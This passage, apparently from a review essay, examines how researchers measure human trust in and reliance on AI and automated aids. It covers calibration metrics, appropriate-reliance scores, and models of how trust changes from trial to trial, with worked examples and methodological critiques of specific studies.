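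A fairer test would correlate TOAST scores with the share of blocks that people gave to Helper, separately for the 90% and 60% versions. Porter and Fealing do not report these correlations.

They conclude that understanding a good system is key to maintaining trust in it, but they report no comparison between people who read the explanation and people who read the placebo text. Uneven dropout would make that comparison difficult anyway. Of the 120 people who left early, 63% had been given the explanation. About a third of the people who read it quit, compared with fewer than a quarter of those who read the placebo text. Those who stayed after reading the explanation may have been unusually patient or interested in the task, which could affect both their trust in Helper and their use of it.

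### How well do ratings predict actions?

Better-designed comparisons still find only a loose connection between reported trust and behavior across people. In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed studies that measured both and found a low average correlation across people. As agents were made more reliable, trust ratings also rose about twice as fast as people's use of the agents. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people preferred AI advice to human advice, but neither kind of advice changed what they did when money was at stake.

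Srinivasan and Thomason seem to have found the opposite. In their three main groups, trust ratings correlated with switch rates on the next problem at between 0.80 and 0.95. One group was 20 doctors diagnosing patients from descriptions of their symptoms. When the doctors' trust was high, they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower.

The two results are compatible because they concern different questions. Srinivasan and Thomason grouped the trials by trust rating, regardless of who gave it, and calculated one switch rate for each rating. Averaging over many trials removes most of the differences between individuals, so the correlation is little evidence of how well we could predict one person's behaviour from her rating. It also mixes two effects: people may switch more when their own trust rises, and people who generally trust the AI may switch more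 than people who don't.

### Trust minus self-confidence

Trust and reliance are only loosely connected, partly because people compare the agent with themselves. A participant who rates her trust in Blue at 7 out of 10 has good reason to rely on it if she rates her confidence in herself at 4, but not if she rates it at 9. Lee and Moray therefore proposed subtracting self-confidence from trust to get a measure known as *relative trust*.

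Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, asked 160 people to judge whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. Participants judged 40 pairs alone and 40 with a simulated face-recognition system. The researchers told them the system was right 95% of the time. Before using the system, participants rated their trust in it and their confidence in themselves from 0 to 10.

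Average accuracy rose from 82% to 91% with the system's help. People who were already good at the task had less room to improve, so Carragher and colleagues calculated how much of the possible improvement each person achieved. Someone who went from 26 to 33 correct answers out of 40 gained 7 of a possible 14, or 50%.

Relative trust had a modest correlation of 0.32 with this improvement, compared with 0.18 for trust alone. This may be partly because people who rated their trust highly also tended to rate their self-confidence highly. Some people choose high numbers for everything, and subtracting one rating from the other reduces the effect of that habit.

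Improvement is only an indirect measure of reliance. Almost anyone who follows a system more will do better if it is right 95% of the time, but high relative trust in a poor system would probably make people do worse. The ratings are also a poor guide to people's real ability, since self-confidence was almost uncorrelated with how well they had just done alone. Even when shown the system's accuracy, 79% of participants predicted that they would score below 95% with its help, although they could have reached 95% by copying it.

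### Reading trust from the body

Physical signals such as heart rate could in principle show changes in trust without interrupting the task. Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues (2025) tried to predict trust ratings from such signals in *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures*. Twelve people each spent four sessions supervising a simulated system that looked for troop movements in satellite data. The system was right 67% of the time in some sessions and 84% in others.

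The task paused every 45 seconds so that participants could move a slider to show how much they agreed with "I trust this autonomous system", giving 192 ratings per person. Sensors recorded their heartbeat, breathing, skin conductance, eye movements, and the electrical activity and blood oxygen in their brains. Participants also completed Jian's questionnaire after every six-minute trial. The slider ratings and questionnaire scores shared about 72% of their variation, which is good evidence that a single rating can replace the longer scale in a task like this.

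The researchers then built a statistical model to predict the slider ratings from the signals, participants' actions on screen, and their background and personality. They held back one trial in six from every session and used the model to predict the ratings in those trials. The model explained 64% of the variation in those ratings, with a typical error of 13% of the slider's length.

This does not mean that the sensors could measure a stranger's trust, because the model had already seen other trials from the same person on the same day, and some participants gave consistently high or low ratings. The version built from all the data used 14 pieces of background information, which is probably enough to tell twelve people apart and predict each one's usual rating. The predictions got worse when Rindfuss and colleagues tested the approach on people whose data it had not seen. They did not report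 how well the model would do without the sensor data, so we can't tell how much that data added.

Physical signals are also hard to interpret. Skin conductance and heart rate can change because a person sees a risk, regardless of what she thinks of the agent. Because Rindfuss and colleagues fitted their model to slider ratings, it will reproduce any errors in those ratings. Sensors may eventually help with pilots or drone operators who cannot stop to answer questions, but asking participants is much easier in a laboratory experiment.

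## How is the gap between perceived and actual capability calculated?

Suppose our participant has checked a long series of luggage images with both agents, and the experimenter asks how often each will be right in future. She estimates 80% for Blue and 70% for Green, but their actual capabilities are 90% and 60%. She has underrated Blue by 10 points and overrated Green by 10, so her average error is zero even though both estimates are wrong. She also thinks the agents are 10 points apart when they are 30 apart. Her estimates still lead her to the best choice, which is to take Blue's advice and ignore Green's, because she is right on 75% of images when she works alone.

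Three measures describe these results:

bias = average of (estimate − actual capability)

absolute error = average of |estimate − actual capability|

sensitivity = (estimate for Blue − estimate for Green) / (Blue's actual capability − Green's actual capability)

Her bias is (−10 + 10) / 2 = 0, her absolute error is (10 + 10) / 2 = 10 points, and her sensitivity is 10 / 30, or about 0.33. A sensitivity of 1 means a person's estimates differ by as much as the agents do, 0 means the person sees no difference between the agents, and a negative value means the person ranked them the wrong way round. Sensitivity measures what Lee and See called resolution. With three or more agents, it is the slope of a line through the person's estimates plotted against actual capability.

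Errors can also cancel out across people. If half of a group overrates Blue by ten points and the other half underrates it by ten, the group's average estimate is correct even though each person is off by ten points. Experimenters should therefore calculate each person's absolute error before averaging.

### Why one agent is not enough

An experiment with a single agent can't separate knowledge of that agent from a general opinion of machines. Consider three more participants:

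| Participant | Estimate for Blue | Estimate for Green | Bias | Absolute error | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ours | 80% | 70% | 0 | 10 | 0.33 |
| Expects 90% of any machine | 90% | 90% | +15 | 15 | 0 |
| Expects 75% of any machine | 75% | 75% | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Slightly generous to both | 95% | 65% | +5 | 5 | 1 |

If the experimenter had tested only Blue, the participant who gives every machine an estimate of 90% would have looked like the best judge of the four. Her estimate for Green shows that she has learned nothing about either agent. The last participant overrates Blue by five points, but her estimate of how much better it is than Green is exactly right.

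If each participant sees only one agent, an experimenter can still calculate the group's sensitivity by comparing the average estimates of those who saw Blue and those who saw Green, but can't tell which individuals noticed the difference. *Individual Differences in the Calibration of Trust in Automation* (2014) points out that the same change in an aid's capability can greatly alter one person's trust and barely alter another's. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) evaluates people's sensitivity separately from their calibration.

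The same formulas apply to one agent in different situations. Blue might be right on 98% of tidy bags and 58% of cluttered ones, or 90% overall if one bag in five is cluttered. Someone who estimates 90% for both kinds is right about Blue's average but doesn't know to be more careful with cluttered bags. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025), a review, uses Lee and See's term *specificity* for how finely people make such distinctions in their trust.

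### Which errors matter

Errors of similar size can affect a participant's score differently. If our participant estimated Blue's accuracy at 76%, she would be 14 points too low, but she would still rely on it and lose nothing. If she estimated Green's at 76%, she would be 16 points too high and would start taking its advice, reducing her score from 75% to 60%. Her estimate of her own accuracy also matters. If she thought she was right on only 65% of images when working alone, she would rely on Green even at her original estimate of 70%.

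*Are Well-calibrated Users Effective Users?* (Merritt, Lee and colleagues, 2015) examined whether people who are better calibrated also do better at the task. The automated aid was right 80%, 85%, 90% and 95% of the time in successive blocks, in rising or falling order. Calibration had little association with people's performance or with how well they detected the aid's failures. This may be because anyone who would have scored below 80% alone could do well by relying on the aid in every block, whether they thought it was 80% or 95% accurate. Calibration would probably matter more in an experiment where the aid is sometimes better than the participant and sometimes worse.

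Some researchers ask participants directly how their capability compares with the agent's. Lee, Fong and colleagues (2020), in *Getting to Know One Another*, had 28 people collect shopping items together with a real robot. The robot was better than the participants at picking unspoiled yellow cups (80% success against 50%) and at lifting bottles of cleaning agent, which participants couldn't do. It was worse with small sweets and equally good with green cups. Before the first of five rounds and after every round, participants said whether the robot was better, worse or equal at picking up each item.

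The researchers scored each answer by its distance from the truth. If the robot is better than the participant, "better" scores 0, "equal" scores 1 and "worse" scores 2. Our participant would score 0 for both Blue and Green, because she knows that one is better than she is and the other is worse. The measure suits decisions about who should do what, but it treats a robot that is slightly better the same as one that is far better. Beliefs moved closer to the truth over the five rounds.

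The robot study probably makes people's final beliefs look somewhat more accurate than they were. Lee and colleagues excluded four participants who couldn't pick up the bottle but said after the last round that the robot was worse at it than they were. The four may not have been paying attention, but if they meant their answers, excluding them removed some of the worst errors the measure was supposed to detect.

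### Judging one answer at a time

A participant can know that Green is right 60% of the time without knowing which of its answers to accept. To measure how well she can tell right answers from wrong ones, an experimenter asks her on each trial whether the agent's answer is right. A *hit* is a correct answer she judges to be right, and a *false alarm* is a wrong answer she judges to be right.

Suppose two participants each see 100 of Green's answers, of which 60 are right, and each judges 70 to be right, so both overrate Green by ten percentage points. The first accepts 54 of the 60 correct answers and 16 of the 40 wrong ones, which gives a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 40%. The second accepts 42 correct answers and 28 wrong ones, so both of her rates are 70%, and she distinguishes right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

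The *sensitivity index*, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", turns the two rates into one number:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It is 0 for 50%, 1.28 for 90% and −0.25 for 40%. The first participant's d′ is therefore 1.28 + 0.25 = 1.53, and the second's is 0. Someone who becomes more willing to say "right" will have more hits and more false alarms, but under the standard model her d′ stays the same. d′ therefore measures the ability to spot mistakes separately from a general readiness to accept answers.

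The gap is hard to calculate for a very good agent. In 40 trials, Blue makes only about four mistakes. If a participant spots all four, her false-alarm rate is 0 and its z-score is infinite. A common correction adds half a false alarm and one extra trial. This makes the rate 0.5 / 5, or 10%, but the result then depends largely on the correction.

*Expected calibration error* measures whether people's judgements match an agent's accuracy across different kinds of answer. The experimenter sorts trials into groups, often by the confidence score that the agent displays, and calculates:

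expected calibration error = sum over groups of (share of trials in the group) × |agent's accuracy − perceived accuracy|

Suppose Green marks 20 of its 100 answers as certain and is right on all of them. On the other 80 it is only guessing and gets half right. The two participants might judge them as follows:

| Green's answers | Actually right | First participant judges right | Second participant judges right |
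|---|---|---|---|
| 20 marked certain | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| 80 others | 50% | 62.5% | 70% |

The first participant's error is 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 12.5 = 10 points. The second's is 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 20 = 22 points, because she ignores the mark. Their overall estimates of Green are identical, so measuring bias alone would not have revealed this difference in error.

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, used all of these measures in an experiment on how people learn to interpret an AI's confidence scores. They measured perceived accuracy as the share of answers that people judged to be right. This can misstate the beliefs of people who know exactly how accurate the agent is. Someone who knows that Blue is right 90% of the time, but can't tell which answers are wrong, will make the fewest mistakes by judging every answer to be right. The formula would then count them as believing that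 Blue is 100% accurate. The problem is smaller in Li and Steyvers' experiment because the scores there were almost enough to tell whether the AI was right. In other experiments it would be safer to ask for a percentage on each trial.

Chance also inflates expected calibration error when groups contain few trials. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of being right at one confidence level, and a participant judges each answer right or wrong at random, with equal probability. Over five trials, the percentage of answers that are right and the percentage judged right will differ by about 25 points on average, even though both approach 50% in the long run.

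### Was the reliance appropriate?

The measures so far concern beliefs. To find out whether people also use an agent well, many researchers count how often they accept its correct answers and reject its wrong ones. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, object that people often agree with the AI already. They therefore have participants answer first, and analyse only the trials on which exactly one of the two is right:

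relative AI reliance = wrong first answers that the person corrects by following the AI / all trials where she was wrong and the AI was right

relative self-reliance = correct first answers that she keeps / all trials where she was right and the AI was wrong

Our participant now uses the version of Green that marks some answers as certain. She gets 75 of the 100 images right on her own, and her mistakes are unrelated to Green's. She disagrees with Green on 5 of the certain answers, and Green is right on all 5. She also disagrees with it on 40 of the others, where Green is right on 10 and she is right on 30. Suppose she ignores the mark and switches to Green's answer on 9 of the 45 disagreements. She switches on 3 of the 15 where Green is right, so her relative AI reliance is 20%. She keeps her own answer on 24 of the 30 where she is right, so her relative self-reliance is 80%.

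She follows Green's advice 20% of the time whether it is right or wrong, so her 80% score only means that she rarely switches. A high score on one measure is evidence that someone can tell good advice from bad only if the other score is high enough too.

Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures with 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was normally 86% accurate, but the researchers chose reviews on which it was right half the time. Half the participants saw only its answer, while the rest also saw which words had influenced it. The average scores were:

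| Group | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Share of wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 29.6% | 71.9% | 28.1% |
| Answer and highlighted words | 38.9% | 69.5% | 30.6% |

The last column, which is 100% minus relative self-reliance, suggests that people in the first group could hardly recognise wrong advice, since they followed right and wrong advice almost equally often. The researchers, however, take the 71.9% as a sign that they could.

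The highlighted words may have increased the gap between following right and wrong advice by about seven points, though the standard error is roughly six if we treat the four percentages as independent. The changes in accuracy are better evidence. After seeing the AI's advice, people's accuracy fell by 1.6 points in the first group and rose by 2.5 points in the second, a statistically significant difference.

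A combined score can mislead. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But it detected no difference between the explanations' effects on how often people followed correct advice and how often they followed incorrect advice, and it warns against reading the gain as better judgement. When an agent is usually right, following it more often is enough to raise the score. Blue, for example, would be right in three-quarters of its disagreements with our participant. If she followed it in a random half of them, half of her decisions would count as appropriate, and if she followed it in all of them, three-quarters would.

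Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. Someone who always follows Blue gets 90% right, the same as Blue, so she fails this test even if nothing in the images could have helped her spot its mistakes. The researchers acknowledge that always following the better party is right when errors are random, and limit their definition to tasks where some errors are recognisable. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) distinguishes between judging reliance by its outcome and by the strategy behind it. Always following Blue would be sensible by the second standard.

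### Comparing people with the best possible choices

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, grade the strategy by comparing people with an imaginary decision-maker who makes the best use of the available information. They define a person's *reliance level* as the share of disagreements in which she chooses the AI's answer. Our participant's level with Green is 9 / 45, or 20%. They then compare four scores, which in her case are:

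| What she does | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Always follows the better of the two, here herself (*rational baseline*) | 75 |
| Makes the best choice on each image (*rational benchmark*) | 80 |
| Makes the best choices while still following Green 9 times | 78 |
| What she actually did | 72 |

To reach 80, she would follow Green only on the five disagreements where it is certain. This makes the ideal reliance level 5 / 45, or 11%, so she over-relies on Green. If she still followed it nine times, she would do best to add four of its guesses. On average, one of these would be right and three wrong, reducing her score to 78.

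Her total loss of eight points has two parts. She loses two points by following Green too often, which Guo and colleagues call *reliance loss*, and six by following it on the wrong images, which they call *discrimination loss*. They divide each loss by the gap between benchmark and baseline, here five points, to compare different tasks.

This approach separates misjudging how often an AI is right from failing to use what can be seen in each case, two problems that the usual counts combine. Under Guo and colleagues' definition, but not Raees and Papangelis's, someone who always follows Blue does not over-rely on it if she cannot tell when it is wrong. Guo and colleagues suggest that a stated accuracy figure may help with the first problem, and better incentives or displays with the second.

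But both losses are calculated only from people's choices, so they can't show whether a participant follows Green too often because she overrates it (an appraisal error) or even though she rates it accurately (an intent error). To tell these apart, the experimenter also needs her estimates of Green's capability.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed three earlier experiments. In one, Bansal and colleagues had people answer law-school admission questions with an AI of about their own ability. People and the AI did better together than either did alone, but adding explanations brought no further improvement. Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations had made people over-rely on the AI. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the AI somewhat too often, but that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions.

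In Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that they would have scored higher in every condition by always following it. Even choosing perfectly between the AI's answers and their own would have added little, so the experiment was a poor test of whether people and AI can do better together.

The benchmark is hard to calculate when every case is different. Guo and colleagues' main analyses treat each case as unique, which in effect lets the imaginary decision-maker know the right answers. She would know which 15 disagreements Green got right and would score 90 instead of 80. The ideal reliance level would rise from 11% to 33%, and our participant, at 20%, would appear to *under*-rely. To avoid this problem, the researchers repeated their analysis with similar cases grouped together, and they report that their conclusions held.

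People using automated aids often fall short of even modest standards. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, participants judged which of two colours dominated an image, with help from a 93% reliable aid. They told the images apart far less well than the statistical ideal, and their performance was closest to the two least efficient of seven models of how people might combine their judgement with an aid's. In Carragher and colleagues' face-matching experiment, even participants who trusted the system scored below the 95% it achieved alone.

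### Trust ratings have no percentage

All these calculations require the participant's answer to be in the same unit as the agent's accuracy, so they can't use trust ratings. If our participant rates her trust in Blue at 7 out of 10, she may consider 7 a high mark and give no machine more than 8. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (2026) notes that most tools for measuring trust also depend on context.

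*Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* avoids the problem of mismatched units by defining over-trust as overestimating an agent's reliability, but this measures perceived capability rather than trust. Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Calibration*, try to solve the problem with scales for trust, reliance and capability on which zero means none and 60 is twice 30. Ratios are then meaningful within each scale, but it doesn't follow that 60 units of trust are the appropriate amount for an agent that is correct 60% of the time.

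Differences between trust ratings are easier to interpret. If a participant gives agent Blue a 7 and agent Green a 5, she has at least noticed which is better. The experimenter can then test whether a different briefing widens the gap, although there is no correct size for it.

Sorting people into categories hides this uncertainty. *CRiDiT* (2026), a testbed that tracks trust while people use an AI system, labelled 144 steps as over-trust, well-calibrated or under-trust, with thresholds that varied between scenarios. In a financial scenario, it labelled 20 of the 27 steps by people without financial expertise as over-trust. But every session began in under-trust because of how the testbed worked, so some of the 48 under-trust labels reflect the method. Our participant under-trusts Blue and over-trusts Green if the threshold is 5 points, but is well calibrated on both if it is 15.

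Asking people whether their trust is appropriate doesn't help much either. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* did this because it had no measure of system performance, and it calls the result "self-assessed" calibration. Our participant would presumably say her trust in both agents was about right, or she would have changed her estimates.

### True accuracy and the accuracy people saw

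If the experimenter leaves the number of mistakes to chance, the accuracy a participant sees can differ from the accuracy the script aimed for. Suppose that in 20 trials with each agent, our participant saw Blue get 16 right and Green 14. Her estimates of 80% and 70% would then match what she saw exactly, even if the script aimed for different figures. An experimenter should therefore calculate the error against both the scripted accuracy and the accuracy each person saw.

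Low sensitivity can be reasonable even if both agents perform exactly as intended. Suppose she began by expecting any screening software to be right 75% of the time, and held this *prior belief* as firmly as if she had already seen 40 answers, 30 of them right. She then sees Blue get 18 out of 20. Together these make 48 out of 60, so her *posterior belief* should be 80%. Green gets 12 out of 20, which makes 42 out of 60, or 70%. These are the estimates she gave at the start, and her sensitivity of one-third is the 20 answers she saw from each agent divided by the total of 60. After 200 answers from each agent, the same reasoning would give 87.5% and 62.5%, and a sensitivity of 0.83. An experimenter has to show that she had enough evidence to do better before calling her estimates a failure to learn.

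## How does trust change from one trial to the next?

Researchers who record trust or belief after every trial can look for a rule that predicts a participant's next rating from her last one and what the agent has just done.

### Faults in a pasteurisation plant

Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment led to one of the earliest rules for how trust changes between trials. Participants ran a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant, and could control each of its two pumps and its heater by hand or leave it on automatic. They completed 60 trials over three days and rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each one. On trial 26 a pump failed to respond properly. Around trial 40 a pump failed again, and this time the fault continued over subsequent trials. Trust rose slowly while the plant worked and fell sharply when a pump failed.

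Lee and Moray first tried to explain each rating by the plant's performance and faults on the same trial. As Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, point out, that approach ignores everything that happened earlier. Lee and Moray therefore added the previous trial:

T(t) = φ₁T(t − 1) + A₁P(t) + A₁φ₂P(t − 1) + A₂F(t) + A₂φ₃F(t − 1) + a(t)

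| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| T(t) | Trust on this trial |
| φ₁T(t − 1) | The share of the last trial's trust that carries over |
| A₁P(t) | The effect of the plant's performance now, measured as its output divided by its input |
| A₁φ₂P(t − 1) | The remaining effect of its performance on the last trial |
| A₂F(t) | The effect of a fault now |
| A₂φ₃F(t − 1) | The remaining effect of a fault on the last trial |
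| a(t) | Random variation that the other terms don't explain |

Suppose that 60% of trust carries over from one trial to the next (φ₁ = 0.6), that a fault immediately lowers trust by 2 points, and that the other terms stay constant. After a single fault, trust is 2 points below its usual level, then 1.2 points below on the next trial and 0.7 on the one after. If the fault continues, the shortfall grows from 2 points to 3.2 and then 3.9 on successive trials, and eventually approaches 5. The equation can describe both a brief dip and a long decline. Lee (1992) reports in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* that the effects of temporary and continuous faults were spread over several trials.

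Faults have their own term because a fault can reduce trust even if the plant's output stays high, for example when the operator notices it and takes over by hand.

If a fault lowered trust by four points instead of two, the equation would predict that a continuous fault eventually lowers trust by ten points, which is impossible on a scale from 1 to 10. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues also object that Lee and Moray did not explain why the effects should simply add up, and that the equation needs measures of performance and faults that other tasks may not provide. The wording of the trust question may also have affected the results. Participants read that they would assess "the plant's performance" on four criteria, one of which was trust. Dekarske, Kong and Joshi, whose time-series model of trust in autonomous searchers derives from this one, suggest that this wording may have led people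 to base their ratings on performance alone.

### What one failure costs

The plant failed so rarely that each fault may have come as a shock. Yang and colleagues tested whether failures still matter more than successes when failures are common. Their picture-recognition aid made up to 12 mistakes in 40 trials. People needed help with the task because they had seen 150 pictures for two seconds each and then spent four minutes writing down what they knew about four famous people.

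Because participants answered before and after seeing the advice, the researchers could sort the changes in trust by what had happened on the trial. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average changes were:

| First answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
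| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

In rows that differ only in the aid's advice, a mistake lowered trust roughly three times as much as a correct recommendation raised it. When the participant was right throughout, for example, trust fell by 3.7 after a mistake and rose by 1.2 after a correct recommendation. At those rates, trust would stay level overall if the aid was right about 76% of the time. The same calculation for participants who were wrong throughout gives 72%. Both figures fall within the 70% to 80% range where Yu and colleagues found the dividing line in their glass-inspection experiments.

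People gained more trust when the aid corrected a wrong first answer (+1.9) than when it agreed with a right one (+1.2). This makes sense if trust depends on whether an agent helps, because the aid was right in both cases but participants needed it only in the first.

The aid's mistakes also reduced trust more when people followed its advice. Among people whose first answer was right, trust fell by 5.0 points if they switched to the aid's wrong answer and by 3.7 if they kept their own. Yang and colleagues call this *outcome bias*, because people judged the same kind of mistake by how the trial turned out. Some of the difference may instead arise because people are more likely to follow an aid they already trust, and a high rating can drop further.

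Lee and Moray's equation can represent this imbalance if it uses different coefficients for good and bad performance. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) takes this approach with a *switched* model, which has several linear equations and a signal that determines which one applies. *Computational Modeling of the Dynamics of Human Trust during Human-Machine Interactions* instead adds terms for accumulated trust and for people's expectations. Its first experiment had 581 participants.

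### Keeping a running count

In a linear equation with fixed coefficients, the hundredth failure does as much damage as the first. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, proposed a model in which each new experience matters less as experience accumulates. It keeps two running totals, α for good experiences and β for bad ones, and predicts trust from their ratio:

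trust = α / (α + β)

α increases by a fixed amount *w*ˢ after a success, and β increases by *w*ᶠ after a failure. The starting values of α and β describe the person's trust before the first trial. The model represents uncertainty about trust with a Beta distribution, a bell-like or skewed curve over the range from 0 to 1, and the formula gives the average of that curve.

Suppose a participant starts with α = 7 and β = 3, so her trust is 7/10, or 70%. A success adds 1 to α, but a failure adds 2 to β. A success on the first trial would raise her trust to 8/11, or 73%, while a failure would lower it to 7/12, or 58%. After 80 successes and 20 failures, α is 87, β is 43 and her trust is 67%. Another failure would now lower it by only one point, compared with nearly twelve at the start. If the agent continues to be right 80% of the time, her trust will settle at about 67%.

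Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people in the 2017 drone experiment by Yang, Unhelkar and colleagues. Participants steered four simulated drones with a joystick while checking the drones' warnings of threats, and rated their trust after each of 100 trials. To predict one person's ratings, Guo and Yang first learned the typical range of starting values and weights from the other 38. They then adjusted the model using that person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that.

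The typical error was 7 points out of 100, compared with 10 for Lee and Moray's model and 14 for Optimo. Guo and Yang had to simplify both of those models to use only the drones' record of successes and failures. Optimo normally also uses people's behaviour, such as when they intervene, so the comparison doesn't show how accurate it would be with all its usual information. It would also be useful to compare the running count with a forecast that just repeats each person's last known rating, because such a forecast may be hard to beat once trust has settled.

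For most people, the fitted weight was larger for failures than for successes. This could mean that failures made a stronger impression, but it could also reflect how people use a trust scale. If an agent is right 80% of the time and both weights are equal, the model predicts that trust will settle at 80. If someone knows how accurate the agent is but considers 60 a fair trust rating, fitting the model to her ratings would require a failure weight 2.7 times her success weight. She would seem to overreact to failures, even though her belief about the agent was correct.

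Guo and Yang sorted the participants into three types. "Bayesian decision makers" changed their trust much as the model predicted, "oscillators" had trust that rose and fell much more, and "disbelievers" had low trust throughout. Four people almost always gave very low ratings. The researchers grouped people by their average trust and the size of the model's errors, so the oscillators are partly the people whose trust the model predicted badly. Their ratings may have changed for different reasons.

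The model also assumes that the agent's capability stays the same. After a thousand trials with a reliable drone, it would take many failures to lower the predicted trust much, even if the drone had obviously broken.

### Belief updating at half the Bayesian rate

When participants estimate the chance that an agent's next answer will be right, researchers can compare their changes of mind with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju did this in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*. Their 240 participants, all adults in the US, did three tasks with a simulated AI assistant:

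| Task | AI's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge whether a sentence is grammatical | 30% |
| Plan a one-day trip | 60% |
| Answer a question about a picture | 90% |

Each task had ten trials, and the AI made a fixed number of mistakes in random positions. Participants did the tasks in different orders, with all six orders used equally often. On each trial, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, even if they had not used it. Finally, they estimated the chance that the AI would be right on the next trial.

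As in the screening-software example, the benchmark counts a prior belief as a number of earlier observations. After each outcome, the belief should move by:

Bayesian step = (outcome − current belief) / (weight of prior + number of outcomes seen)

A success counts as 100% and a failure as 0%. Suppose someone starts at 70% and gives that estimate the weight of five observations. If the AI's first answer is right, she should move up by (100 − 70) / 6, or 5 points, to 75%. If it is wrong, she should move down by 70 / 6, or about 12 points, to about 58%. A person who updates at half this rate would move to 72.5% after a success and about 64% after a failure.

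To measure the weight of each person's prior, the researchers asked them before the first trial what they would believe if the AI's next answer was right, and what they would believe if it was wrong. If someone who starts at 70% answers 75% and 58%, their prior counts as much as five observations. If they answer 71% and 68%, it counts as much as about 29.

On average, participants adjusted their estimates in the right direction, but only 0.52 times as far as the Bayesian benchmark. At half the Bayesian rate, our example participant would end the grammar task at 57% after seeing three correct answers out of ten, while a Bayesian would end at 43%. If she started the picture task at 70% and saw nine correct answers, she would end at 77% instead of 83%. Her estimates for the two tasks would then be 20 points apart, compared with 40 for the Bayesian and an actual gap of 60.

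The benchmark depends heavily on the hypothetical questions. If people overestimate how much one answer would change their minds, their priors will seem too weak and the Bayesian updates will be too large. People would then seem slow to update only because they changed their minds less than they had predicted. Random errors in the hypothetical answers would also tend to pull the measured rate towards zero.

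Many people's hypothetical answers were not usable, and the main analysis covers only 3,430 changes of belief from an experiment with 7,200 trials. A looser check on the answers allowed 5,670 changes and gave a similar rate of 0.47. This makes it less likely that the result depends on which people the researchers included, but it doesn't correct for people who predict their own reactions badly.

### Beliefs carried into the next task

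Biswas and colleagues also found that people carried their opinion of the AI from one task to the next. If one participant's belief at the end of a task was ten points higher than another's, her prior for the next task was typically three to four points higher. The researchers compare this carryover with a rational benchmark of zero, because the tasks are unrelated.

Expecting zero carryover between tasks seems too strict. Participants dealt with the same assistant throughout, and an AI's failure at one task can be some evidence that it is badly made. Someone whose roof still leaks after a builder repairs it may sensibly hesitate to let him fix the kitchen. How much people should carry over depends on how strongly an AI's abilities at different tasks are correlated, and ten trials at one task can't measure that.

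People who give high estimates for everything will have high beliefs in one task and high priors in the next. The analysis allowed for personal differences, but it may not have removed them completely because each person changed tasks only twice. The random order of the tasks provides better evidence. When the researchers left earlier beliefs out of the analysis, the AI's accuracy on the previous task still predicted the next prior. Once they included those beliefs, accuracy did not detectably improve the prediction, as we would expect if experience affects the next prior by changing people's beliefs.

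But the AI was always worst at grammar and best at pictures, so an effect of having seen a bad AI can't be separated from an effect of having just done grammar exercises. People who use chatbots to correct their writing may also have found it hard to believe that an AI could be right only 30% of the time, when a coin toss would be right half the time on a yes-or-no question.

Biswas and colleagues defend the design by saying that the accuracies follow the real order of difficulty for language models, and that each person had to experience several accuracies. They could have met the second requirement without tying each accuracy to one task, by rotating the accuracies across tasks so that everyone still saw all three. For example, a third of participants could have had the 30% AI for grammar, a third for travel and a third for pictures.

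The confounding matters more for differences in use between tasks than for the finding about slow updating, which is based on each person's changes within a task. People let the AI answer less often in grammar than in the other tasks, possibly because the AI was bad at grammar, because they were confident in their own grammar, or both.

Beliefs did help predict these choices. Holding the other constant, a ten-point increase in belief raised the odds of letting the AI answer by about 21%, and a ten-point increase in self-confidence lowered them by about 14%. People who generally trusted automation also started out more optimistic, with a prior about eight points higher for each extra point on a five-point questionnaire.

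### Learning what an AI's confidence means

If an AI reports its confidence in each answer, people have to learn both how often the AI is right overall and what its confidence reports mean. Li and Steyvers studied this with 200 people, who each completed 50 trials in a session of about nine minutes.

On each trial, participants watched moving coloured dots for one second. They then saw the AI's answer as to which colour had the most dots, and its confidence to the nearest 10%. They judged whether the answer was right and immediately learned whether their judgement was correct. There were equal numbers of each colour, so watching the dots didn't help. The AI's answer counted as right on half the trials, and participants could tell which ones only from its confidence.

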